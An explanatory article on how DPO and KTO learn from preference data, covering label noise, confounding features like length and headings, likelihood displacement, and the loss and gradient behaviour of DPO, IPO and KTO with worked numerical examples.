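# What DPO and KTO learn from preference data, and how to separate signal from noise

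## What are DPO, KTO and preference data?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) train a language model on judgements about responses. DPO uses comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, while KTO uses single responses, each marked desirable or undesirable. Developers usually apply either method once a model can already follow instructions. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, and *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced KTO. Both remain in use. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of openly documented language models, uses DPO after imitation training and before reinforcement learning, and *MR-Align* (2025) builds on KTO to make reasoning models more factual.

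Preference data consists of the prompts, responses and labels used to train models with DPO and KTO. A label marks the better response but doesn't record why it is better, which is much of the reason it's hard to explain what these methods teach a model.

### Log-probability, imitation and the reference model

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens already written. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For example, a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 has a probability of 0.1.

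Such products soon become tiny, so researchers add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. The log-probability of the three-token response is about −2.3. Longer responses tend to have lower log-probabilities, regardless of quality, because the sum has more negative terms. If every token had probability 0.8, a response of 120 tokens would have a log-probability of about −27 and one of 300 tokens about −67.

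Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate given responses by raising their log-probability. Its data contains no examples of responses to avoid. Preference training generally starts from an SFT model, and developers keep a frozen copy of it, called the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the SFT model that wrote the dataset's responses as the reference model. If that model hasn't been released, they make a substitute by running SFT on the chosen responses.

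DPO and KTO measure how the model in training differs from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives a response a log-probability of −67 and the model in training gives it −62. The difference is +5, so the response has become about 148 times as likely. The response's implicit reward is this difference multiplied by β, a positive constant that the developer sets. If β is 0.1, the implicit reward is 0.5. At the start of training the two models are identical, so every response has an implicit reward of zero, whatever its length.

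### What the two methods do with labels

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. An unpaired label marks a single response as desirable or undesirable, such as a user's click on a thumbs-up button. A pair is easy to split into two unpaired labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues counted every chosen response as desirable and every rejected one as undesirable, which turned n pairs into 2n examples. They rightly called this assumption naive, since a chosen response can be better than the rejected one and still be undesirable, as when both give wrong answers to a sum.

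DPO trains the model to raise the implicit reward of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one. KTO uses individually labelled responses and moves their implicit rewards above or below a shared reference point. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people value gains and losses relative to such a point. The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains two models in turn. Developers first fit a separate reward model to preference pairs so that it can score any response. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the reference model. DPO and KTO don't use a separate reward model or sample new responses during training. For this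 reason, the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likens DPO to supervised learning.

In the standard form of DPO or KTO, the dataset is fixed before training starts. If the model learns a bad habit from it, such as padding its answers, no new labels are added during training to correct it. A reward model may still have shaped the result, because developers often use one to produce or filter the labels beforehand.

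The responses can come from any source. Those sampled from the model in training are called on-policy. Rafailov and colleagues describe a procedure in which people compare two responses sampled from the reference model, but they note that practitioners would rather reuse public datasets. Most of the responses in such datasets came from other models and reflect those models' typical length and style.

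### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn from comparisons, one needs some account of how scores produce wins. RLHF and DPO commonly take theirs from a model that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a score s, and the probability that response A beats response B is

P(A beats B) = exp(s(A)) / [exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B))] = σ(s(A) − s(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A difference of 1 gives 0.73, a difference of 2 gives 0.88 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

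The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 5 and 4 give the same predicted preferences as scores of −4 and −5, so we can't tell from comparisons alone whether both responses are excellent or both are poor. More generally, Rafailov and colleagues state that adding the same amount to every score for a given prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged.

The formula also allows for disagreement among careful annotators. When A scores one point higher than B, it predicts that 27% of labels will favour B. A label favouring the lower-scoring response is therefore weak evidence of carelessness when the scores are close, and much stronger evidence when they are far apart.

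A more serious limitation is that s is a single number. Correctness, clarity, tone and length may all contribute to it, and the formula does not separate them. DPO replaces the scores with implicit rewards and has the same limitation. KTO does not use the Bradley-Terry formula in its loss, but its labels also do not record why a response was considered desirable or undesirable.

### Who or what supplies the labels

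Preference data originally came from human annotators, who read two responses and pick the one they prefer. This is slow and costly. Ethayarajh and colleagues' practical argument for KTO was that yes-or-no verdicts on single responses are cheaper and more plentiful.

Many developers now use a judge model, a language model instructed to compare or grade responses. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers of Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, started from 271,000 prompts, collected responses from several strong models and had GPT-4o score them. The highest-scoring response to each prompt became the chosen one and a lower-scoring response the rejected one. The paper puts the cost of the GPT-4o labels at about $10,000. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) lists three influences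 on judge models' decisions that earlier research identified as weaknesses: the response's length, its formatting, and the likeness between the judge and the model that wrote it.

A reward model can also label pairs or check existing labels. The difference between its scores for the two responses is the score margin. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran a reward model over five public datasets. In four of them (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer), it gave the chosen response the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. Scores and labels disagreed less often in the fifth, a collection of programming pairs, perhaps because faults such as syntax errors are easier to spot. The remaining 20–30% in the other four is not a label error rate, because the reward model also makes mistakes, and Djuhera and colleagues suggest that some pairs contain nearly identical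 responses, for which any label is close to random.

For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) built one of its datasets this way, from maths problems with several worked solutions each. In each pair, the chosen response has the correct final answer and the rejected response has an incorrect one. An automatic checker verified most of the answers, and a judge model verified the rest. These labels reliably show whether the final answer is correct, but not whether the reasoning is sound, so a lucky guess passes and a sound argument with a slip in its last line fails.

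The method that takes the least work doesn't inspect the responses at all. Geng and colleagues had a larger and a smaller model from the same family answer each prompt, and treated the larger model's response as chosen. One of their datasets paired Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They acknowledged that the rule is noisy, since the smaller model sometimes gives the better answer. *Olmo 3* applies the rule with a much wider gap, pairing a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with one of 0.6 billion, partly because too few models had open reasoning traces to give a judge a varied pool. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on those pairs.

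Lee and colleagues distinguish two gaps. The generator-level gap is the difference in capability between the models that wrote the chosen and rejected responses. The sample-level gap is the difference in judged quality between the two responses in a pair. The size rule assumes that a generator-level gap will produce sample-level gaps in the right direction most of the time. This assumption often holds within one model family but can fail across families. For example, Curci and colleagues found that a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters outperformed a Qwen 1.5 model with 4 billion.

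The size rule also introduces differences that nobody intended to reward, such as length. When Curci and colleagues paired Qwen3 models of 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, the chosen response was longer in about 82% of pairs. The figure was about 55% in a dataset with the same prompts but with many generators and a judge.

### One pair, several explanations

For example, a prompt might ask how many pencils a teacher has left after buying 7 boxes of 12 and handing out 15. Response A takes 300 tokens, sets out its working under headings and reaches the correct answer, 69. Response B takes 120 tokens of plain text, adds the 15 instead of subtracting it, and gives 99. The label marks A as chosen and B as rejected.

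The label is right, but A differs from B in correctness, length and layout, and the label does not show which difference led the annotator to choose A. The annotator may have checked the arithmetic, or may have seen the headings and assumed that the tidier response was correct. Either way, the training example would be the same. Even knowing the annotator's reason would not tell us what the model learns, because DPO raises the probability of the whole of A relative to the whole of B, including the headings.

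Signal is a difference between the responses that improves the model's behaviour on new prompts when the model is trained on it. If training on many pairs like this one helps the model solve more new word problems, the pairs contained signal about arithmetic.

Label noise means labels that mark the worse response as better, such as a label for B in the example. Noise can be random, as when a tired annotator clicks the wrong button. It can also be systematic. An annotator who always prefers the shorter response will mislabel every pair in which the longer response is better, including this one.

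A confounding feature is a property that goes with the label in the data but is not what the label was meant to reward. Length and headings are candidates here. One pair cannot establish that they are confounders, since the rest of the dataset might contain just as many short, plain winners. Curci and colleagues give a way to measure this. Take a feature that a response either has or lacks, and guess the chosen response from that feature alone, tossing a coin when both responses have it or both lack it. If one fixed model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones, independently of each other, the accuracy of the guess is

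½ + ½ |p(chosen) − p(rejected)|,

where each p is the share of that model's responses with the feature. If 70% of chosen responses have headings and 30% of rejected ones do, headings alone pick out the winner 70% of the time. An uninformative feature would give 50%. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not bring the figure down, because the difference in their habits stays the same.

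Label noise and confounding are easy to confuse, but a dataset can have either without the other. If every label is correct but every winner is also the longer response, quality is confounded with length even though there is no noise. Random labelling errors weaken all the patterns in the data without favouring any particular style. A judge biased towards length causes both problems, because its mistakes are label noise and also make length a better predictor of the label.

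Whether a feature is signal or a confounder depends on the goal of training. Headings are useful in a long manual, for example. In a controlled experiment by Geng and colleagues, the number of bold section headings was the quality to increase, so the formatting was the signal. Length is harder to classify, because some of the extra 180 tokens in response A may be the working that led to 69. A model that learned to write out its steps would produce longer answers and might also get more of them right.

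Failures that might be blamed on the preference pairs can have other causes. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* describes a mixture-of-experts model (a network that routes each token through only some of its parameters) that was less accurate after plain DPO than it had been after SFT. The report describes better responses, with reasoning preserved, after the developers switched off the mechanisms that balance work among the experts.

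### The benchmarks

Researchers usually judge what a model has learned by its scores on standard tests, and six of these recur in experiments on DPO and KTO. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the length control for AlpacaEval 2.

| Benchmark | What it measures |
|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 with length control | How often a judge model, GPT-4 Turbo, prefers a model's responses to GPT-4 Turbo's own on 805 instructions, with a statistical estimate of the result at equal length |
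| GSM8K | Correct final answers to grade-school maths word problems |
| IFEval | Obedience to instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words |
| MMLU | Knowledge of many academic and professional subjects, in multiple-choice questions |
| TruthfulQA | Resistance to common misconceptions |
| LiveCodeBench | Ability to write programs that pass tests |

Confounding features can affect some of these tests more than others. On GSM8K, headings earn no credit unless they help the model reach the right number. AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length but not for any bias the judge has toward headings or lists. IFEval includes constraints on length and layout, so a habit of writing long, formatted answers can change the score even if the model hasn't generally improved at following instructions. In the pencil example, a higher GSM8K score would be better evidence that the model had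 learned arithmetic than a higher score on either of the other two.

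## How does DPO learn from a pair of responses?

DPO and RLHF both aim to produce a model whose responses earn high rewards, while keeping that model close to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues showed how to turn this goal into a loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. Calculating the loss requires only the probabilities that the model being trained and the reference model give to the two responses in a pair.

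### From rewards to a loss

Take a single prompt. Let π(y) be the probability that the model in training gives to response y, and π_ref(y) the probability under the reference model. If r(y) is the reward for y, RLHF looks for the π that maximises

average of r(y) − β × average of log [π(y) / π_ref(y)],

where both averages run over responses sampled from π. The second average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from π_ref. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, and β sets the price of moving.

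This problem has an exact solution. Define a new model by

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. With this definition, the quantity to maximise becomes β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. Z does not depend on π, so the best choice is the one that makes the divergence zero, namely π = π*. For example, suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 1. Under π*, the better one is about 2.7 times as likely as the other if β is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely if β is 0.1.

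Nobody can compute Z in practice, because the sum covers every possible response. But we can rearrange the definition to give the reward:

r(y) = β log [π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z.

The first term is the implicit reward of y under π*. The second is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. The probability that the chosen response beats the rejected one is therefore σ(m), where m is the implicit margin.

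DPO puts the model in training in the place of π* and adjusts it to make the observed labels as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(m), with m = β log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)].

At the start of training m is zero for every pair, so every pair has a loss of log 2, or 0.693.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as built into the DPO loss through the reference model. That is true of the ideal solution, but the loss has no separate term for distance from the reference model. It depends only on the probabilities of the responses in the dataset, so the model can change a great deal on other responses without directly affecting the loss.

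### The gradient and its weight

Training changes the model's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For one pair, that direction is

β × σ(−m) × [∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)],

where ∇ marks the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. Each step thus combines a push to raise the chosen response's log-probability with an equally weighted push to lower the rejected one's.

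The weight σ(−m) is 0.5 when the margin is zero, about 0.05 when it is 3, and about 0.95 when it is −3. The pairs that the model ranks most wrongly therefore have the most influence on training, and those it already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little. A mislabelled pair can also get a large weight if it contradicts the rest of the data. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could make the model's text degenerate.

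"Wrongly" here means relative to the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −50. If training raises the chosen response to −55 and leaves the rejected one at −50, the margin at β = 0.1 is 0.5. The pair then counts as correctly ranked, even though the rejected response is still about 148 times as likely as the chosen one.

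DPO's direct push on a pair of responses starts at the first token that differs. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Suppose two answers to the pencil problem both begin "7 × 12 = 84", after which the chosen one subtracts 15 and the rejected one adds it. The opening contributes the same gradient to both log-probabilities, and DPO gives these contributions equal weights and opposite signs, so they cancel exactly. SFT on the chosen answer would train the opening too.

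Matching words later in the responses don't cancel in this way, because they follow different text. An update aimed at the minus sign can still change the probability of the shared opening, because all tokens depend on the same parameters. If only one response opens with a heading, the two have no shared opening, so everything in both responses, including the layout, contributes to the update.

### When the chosen response becomes less likely

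The loss depends on the difference between two changes and not on the direction of either. Let β be 0.1, and suppose that training produces these log-probabilities:

| | Before | After | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | −50 | −55 | −0.5 |
| Rejected response | −52 | −70 | −1.8 |

The implicit margin is −0.5 − (−1.8) = 1.3, and the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.241, even though the chosen response is now about 148 times less likely than before. The loss would be the same if the chosen response had risen to −45 and the rejected one had fallen to −60.

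Razin and colleagues named this fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement". It isn't necessarily a problem. A response with a log-probability of −50 would appear word for word about once in 5 × 10²¹ samples, so losing that exact wording makes no practical difference. Any harm depends on which responses become more likely instead. They might be rewordings of the chosen response or something worse than both responses in the pair, and the loss for the pair would be the same either way.

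*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reports that probability does move to responses outside the training data, and traces the problem to the rejected response's influence on the loss. In its example, the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. With β at 0.1, raising the chosen response's probability to 1 would add only 0.09 to the margin, whereas lowering the rejected response's probability can increase the margin without limit. A model that gives the two responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05 has a loss of 0.62. A model that gives them 0.04 and 0.0001 has a lower loss, 0.49, even though it is ten times less likely than the reference model to produce the chosen response.

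This ceiling explains less about long responses, since a log-probability of −50 has ample room to rise. For those, a better explanation is that the two pushes interfere with each other. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*, analyse this by separating each update into two directions and two weights, which they call incentives. The directions are the gradients of the two log-probabilities, and they depend on the model and the data. The choice of loss affects only the weights, w(chosen) and w(rejected). In a small step, the chosen response's log-probability changes in proportion to

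w(chosen) × |g(chosen)|² − w(rejected) × g(chosen)·g(rejected),

where g is a gradient, |g| its length, and the dot product measures how far the two gradients point the same way.

Chen and colleagues found that the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities usually point in broadly similar directions, so pushing the rejected response down also lowers the chosen one. Suppose the chosen gradient has length 1, the rejected gradient has length 1.5, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, which makes their dot product 1.2. DPO pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down with equal weight, so the chosen log-probability changes in proportion to 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and the rejected one in proportion to 1.2 − 2.25 = −1.05. Both fall, but the margin grows because the rejected one falls faster.

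The chosen push would need 1.2 to 1.875 times the weight of the rejected push for the chosen response's probability to hold steady or rise while the rejected one's falls. At a higher ratio, both probabilities would rise. The range narrows as the two gradients become more alike and vanishes when they point the same way. DPO's ratio is always 1, whatever the range for a given pair.

### Keeping the chosen response likely

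A common remedy is to add an SFT loss on the chosen response, but Cho and colleagues note that this loss can dominate training. At common settings (β = 0.1 and an SFT loss weight of 1), the SFT term pushes the chosen response up at least ten times as hard as the DPO term, and the imbalance grows as the DPO weight shrinks. The SFT term also trains any opening that the two responses share, so the updates to that opening no longer cancel.

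Their own remedy, Bounded-DPO, limits how much the loss can gain from the rejected response. It replaces π(rejected) in the loss with the mixture

λ π(rejected) + (1 − λ) π_ref(rejected),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. Even if the model stops producing the rejected response altogether, the mixture stays at or above (1 − λ) π_ref(rejected). To keep the loss below its starting value, the model must then keep π(chosen) at or above (1 − λ) π_ref(chosen). With λ at 0.5, the chosen log-probability can't fall below −50.7 in the worked example, which rules out −55.

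Cho and colleagues prove this floor for a single pair, assuming every training step lowers the loss. Real training averages the loss over many pairs, and the average can fall while the loss for one pair rises, so an individual chosen response could still drop below its floor.

Chen and colleagues keep the original loss but rescale the two pushes during training, a method they call reward calibration. It targets the middle of the permitted range, a ratio of 1.5 in the example above. With Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, it raised DPO's average score on six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4. This gain seems unusually large because the uncalibrated DPO run had failed. That model scored close to chance on two multiple-choice tests, although its GSM8K score was normal, and several other losses reached about 36 without calibration. With Qwen2.5-7B, where plain DPO had not failed, calibration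 raised the average only from 44.8 to 45.3, a difference smaller than the standard error on most of the individual tests.

*Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives a different account, in which displacement can be part of useful learning. It takes the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's for each response, then scales the ratios to add up to 1. If a few responses account for most of the total, training has concentrated probability on them. If the total is spread over many responses, training has flattened the distribution, and responses that were already likely, including chosen ones, tend to lose probability. In the paper's experiments, flattening seemed important for following general instructions, and concentration for answering factual questions. If this account is right, a remedy that always keeps the chosen response from losing probability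 could help on some tasks and hinder on others.

### What the ideal solution looks like

The derivation of DPO assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, drop that assumption and work out which model minimises the loss for a given dataset. Let π_w(y) be the share of chosen responses that are y, and π_l(y) the share of rejected ones. If the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are drawn independently, the ideal model is

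π(y) proportional to π_ref(y) × [π_w(y) / π_l(y)]^(1/β).

Pan and colleagues prove this with calculus, but a shorter argument gives the same result. Suppose you see responses a and b and know that one was chosen and the other rejected, but not which. The odds that a was chosen are π_w(a) π_l(b) to π_w(b) π_l(a). The DPO loss is lowest when the model predicts these odds correctly, that is, when the implicit margin between a and b equals the logarithm of the odds. The implicit reward of each response must therefore equal log [π_w(y) / π_l(y)] plus a constant. Dividing by β and taking exponentials gives the formula.

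For example, suppose that responses come in three types, and that the rejected responses have the same mix of types as the reference model's own output:

| Type | Reference and rejected share | Chosen share | Chosen ÷ rejected | Ideal model, β = 1 | Ideal model, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

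With β = 1, the ideal model produces the three types in the same proportions as the chosen responses. With β = 0.5, the ratios are squared, giving 0.2 × 6.25 = 1.25 for the first type, 0.3 for the second and 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08 for the third. Dividing each result by their total, 1.63, gives the last column. The first type has a larger share than it had among the chosen responses. With β = 0.1, its share would exceed 99.9%.

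Pan and colleagues' formula supports the claim that the best type of response the reference model produces limits what DPO can achieve. If the first type is the best, the ideal model with β below 1 is better on average than the chosen responses, but it still can't produce a type that the reference model never produces. Pan and colleagues make a stronger claim. They conclude that the quality of the chosen responses sets the limit, and think it unreasonable to expect a model to end up much better than the responses it learned from.

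The formula can amplify confounding features in the same way. Suppose that 60% of chosen responses and 40% of rejected ones are correct, that 70% of chosen responses and 30% of rejected ones have headings, and that correctness and headings are unrelated within each group. In the ideal solution at β = 1, correctness multiplies a response's odds by 2.25 and headings multiply them by 5.4. Headings therefore add about twice as much implicit reward as correctness. Lowering β to 0.5 raises the multipliers to about 5 and 30. The ideal model weights each feature by how well it distinguishes chosen from rejected responses, which may have little to do with how much people care about that feature.

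Won and colleagues ask which rejected responses would lead to a desired model π* if the chosen responses came from the reference model. They find that the rejected responses must follow a distribution proportional to π_ref(y) × [π_ref(y) / π*(y)]^β, which agrees with Pan and colleagues' formula. For example, if the reference model gives three responses probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the desired model gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then at β = 1 their shares among the rejected responses would need to be about 0.05, 0.18 and 0.77. In theory, then, a model can learn even when the chosen responses are no better than its own, provided that the rejected ones are worse in the right respects.

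The formula's accuracy on a real dataset depends on whether the chosen and rejected responses are independent. Independence is a reasonable assumption when one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones. But when an annotator compares two responses from the same source, whether a response is chosen depends on the other response in the pair. Suppose two types of response are equally common, their scores differ by 3, and random pairs are labeled using the Bradley-Terry model. The DPO loss is lowest when the implicit margin between the types is 3, but applying the formula to each type's overall share of the chosen and rejected responses gives about 1.95.

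The formula also treats the probability of each response as separately adjustable, as if the model were a table with one entry per response. Under this assumption, Pan and colleagues prove that a response absent from the data gets no update. In a neural network, however, all responses share the same parameters, so training also changes the probabilities of absent responses, as the results on displacement show.

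Pan and colleagues also consider DPO with a fixed set of chosen responses and rejected responses sampled from the model as it trains. If training lowers the probability of all the model's own samples with equal weight, the effects cancel out on average. When β is small, the weights are nearly equal, so DPO is close to SFT on the chosen responses plus a pull towards the reference model. The two methods gave similar scores in their experiment. This analysis suggests that rejected responses matter when they differ systematically from what the model already writes.

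### Stopping at a finite margin

If annotators disagree about a comparison, the DPO loss has a minimum at a finite margin. For example, when the chosen response wins 73% of the time, the loss is lowest at a margin of 1. If the same response always wins, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches a minimum. Most datasets label each pair only once, so the loss usually has no minimum.

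In 2024, Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which sets a target for the margin instead. Let d be the implicit margin divided by β. In the worked example, d is 13. The IPO loss is (d − λ)², where λ is now the target value of d. Chen and colleagues give the weight on both pushes as 2(λ − d), which is zero at the target and negative beyond it. With a target of 13, training on the example pair would stop at the point in the table. With a target of 5, the weight would be −16, and the next step would narrow the gap by making the rejected response more likely and the chosen one less likely.

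A finite target controls the size of the gap but not how the model reaches it. Like DPO, IPO pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down with equal weight, so its loss is the same whether their log-probabilities are −55 and −70 or −45 and −60. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, both responses often lost probability under both IPO and DPO.

### How the parts of the update change roles

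The formulas describe one small step or the end point of training, but not the thousands of steps in between. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, followed a whole DPO run on Pythia-2.8B. They divided the update into positive learning (the push towards chosen responses), negative learning (the push away from rejected ones) and reweighting by σ(−m). They then collected the finished model's responses to a separate set of prompts and checked, at intervals during the run, whether each part of the update made those responses more likely.

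Early in the run, positive learning pushed the model towards its final responses and negative learning pushed it away from them. From about step 3,500, both pushed the model towards those responses, and after about step 5,500 positive learning pushed it away. The two gradients stayed similar in size throughout, so what changed was their direction. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had begun to overfit the chosen responses, and that lowering the probability of rejected responses raised the probability of others that were already likely.

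Negative learning is still useful early in training, and positive learning is still useful late. When Wang and colleagues removed negative learning for the first 3,000 steps, or positive learning from step 6,000, performance fell or training became unstable. They also tried emphasising positive learning early and negative learning late. This produced some gains, but two of the three schedules they plotted led to marked deterioration late in training. Their measure is limited here because it records movement towards wherever the model ended up, even if the model was moving steadily towards bad responses.

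The weight was a poor guide to which pairs were most useful, since pairs in the top third by weight did not consistently contribute more to the final responses than the others. Wang and colleagues interpret the weight as protection against overfitting, because it reduces the influence of pairs the model has already learned. This interpretation fits Rafailov and colleagues' observation that removing the weight could damage the model, but it gives the weight a more modest role than that of a reward signal.

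### Loss and win rate

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, show that a lower DPO loss need not mean a higher win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's response to another model's. A model can rank the pairs in its dataset better while shifting probability to poor responses that the dataset doesn't contain. They show that the mismatch between loss and win rate can persist even when the model trains on fresh responses that it generates during training. They therefore recommend comparing saved versions of a model by win rate as well as loss.

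They also found that how well training optimised its objective predicted the results better than the choice of objective did. They trained Pythia-2.8B with 72 combinations of dataset, objective, β and source of preference judgements, using a reinforcement-learning algorithm to maximise a form of win rate. A lower training loss went with a higher win rate (p ≈ 0.00008). They found no comparable evidence that β, the form of the objective or the source of the judgements was related to win rate. Even perfect access to the judge that scored the final models brought no consistent benefit.

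None of the 72 runs used DPO or IPO, so the experiment doesn't show that the choice between those two is unimportant. In a separate test that included DPO, Zhang and Ranganath calculated the win rate that the ideal solution would achieve at each β and compared it with the results of training. DPO came close to the predicted win rate when β was large but fell short when β was small, where the predicted gains were largest.

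## How does KTO learn from responses labelled one at a time?

With no partner to compare a response with, KTO measures it against an estimate of how far the model has moved in general.

### The loss and the reference point

Let h be a response's implicit reward and k the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues define the loss for one response as

λ_D × [1 − σ(h − k)] if the response is desirable,

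λ_U × [1 − σ(k − h)] if it is undesirable.

The loss for a desirable response falls as its implicit reward rises above k, and the loss for an undesirable one falls as its implicit reward drops below k. The weights λ_D and λ_U are positive and default to 1. At the start of training, the implicit reward and k are both zero, so every response has a loss of 0.5 with the default weights.

In theory, k is β times the KL divergence of the model being trained from the reference model. Measuring that would require fresh samples from the model, which is slow. KTO instead pairs each prompt in a small batch with the response to the next prompt. For each pair, it divides the trained model's probability of the response by the reference model's and takes the log. It then averages the logs, using zero if the average is negative. Suppose four mismatched pairs give 6, −2, 3 and 1. The average is 2, so k is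 0.2 when β is 0.1, and a desirable response with an implicit reward of 0.5 is 0.3 above the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues don't use the correctly matched responses for this estimate because people often chose them as clear examples of good or bad answers, and their implicit rewards are unusually large.

Unlike DPO's loss, KTO's depends on whether each response's implicit reward rises or falls. In the worked example of likelihood displacement, the chosen response's implicit reward fell to −0.5 and the rejected one's to −1.8. With k at zero, the two KTO losses add up to 0.76. If the implicit rewards had moved to 0.5 and −0.8 instead, the DPO loss would have been the same, but the KTO losses would add up to 0.69. KTO's loss is therefore lower when the good response gains probability, but training can still cause displacement because 0.76 is below the starting total of 1.

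KTO's reference point, k, rises with the KL divergence, but KTO treats k as a constant when it calculates each update, so nothing pushes k back down. A higher k only changes how strongly each example affects the model. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore overstate its effect when they argue that the reference point discourages crude changes. They reason that if the model raises the implicit reward of desirable responses in a way that also raises the KL divergence, k rises too and the loss doesn't fall.

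The reference point seems to help in practice. When Ethayarajh and colleagues fixed it at zero, accuracy fell by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies KTO to a diffusion language model, which doesn't write text from left to right. Adding a baseline averaged over each batch raised the model's win rate from 55.5% to 64.8% at one setting and from 60.6% to 65.9% at another.

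### What KTO takes from prospect theory

Prospect theory's value function measures gains and losses from a reference point. With Kahneman and Tversky's median estimates, a gain of x has a value of x^0.88 and a loss of x has a value of −2.25 × x^0.88, so gaining $100 is worth about 58 and losing $100 about −129. The function flattens as gains and losses grow, and a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size.

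KTO keeps prospect theory's reference point and the flattening of its value function for larger gains and losses. It replaces the theory's power function, which made training numerically unstable, with the logistic function. It leaves out the part of the theory about how people misjudge probabilities, such as by overestimating the chance of rare events.

Loss aversion is optional in KTO, and the default weights don't include it. Ethayarajh and colleagues usually got better results by giving desirable responses slightly more total weight than undesirable ones, which is the reverse of loss aversion. A response's weight depends on its label, not on whether its implicit reward is above or below the reference point, so the weights match prospect theory only if training puts every desirable response above that point and every undesirable one below it.

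The psychology is best read as inspiration for a loss function. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that a value function for monetary gambles almost certainly differs from how people judge text.

### The gradient weight

Let d be the signed distance from the reference point: h − k for a desirable response and k − h for an undesirable one. A positive d means that the model agrees with the label. If s = σ(d), the loss is λ(1 − s). The slope of the logistic function at d is s(1 − s), and h changes by β for each unit of log-probability, so the direction that lowers the loss fastest is

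± λβ × s(1 − s) × ∇ log π(y),

with a plus sign for desirable responses and a minus sign for undesirable ones. Leaving out the constants, we can compare KTO's weight with DPO's:

| Signed distance | KTO weight, s(1 − s) | DPO weight, σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| +4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The two columns use different definitions of distance. KTO's distance is between one response's implicit reward and the reference point, while DPO's is the implicit margin m between two responses. Suppose the chosen response has an implicit reward of 2, the rejected one has −2, and the reference point is zero. DPO's distance is then 4 and its weight is 0.018, while KTO's distance is 2 for each response and its weight is 0.105.

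When the model strongly contradicts a label, DPO gives the example nearly its maximum weight, while KTO gives it very little. Suppose someone marks response B in the pencil problem as desirable, even though its answer of 99 is wrong. If the other examples have trained the model to avoid such answers and B's distance is −4, KTO gives B 7% of its starting weight. Under DPO, a reversed pair with an implicit margin of −4 would have about twice its starting weight.

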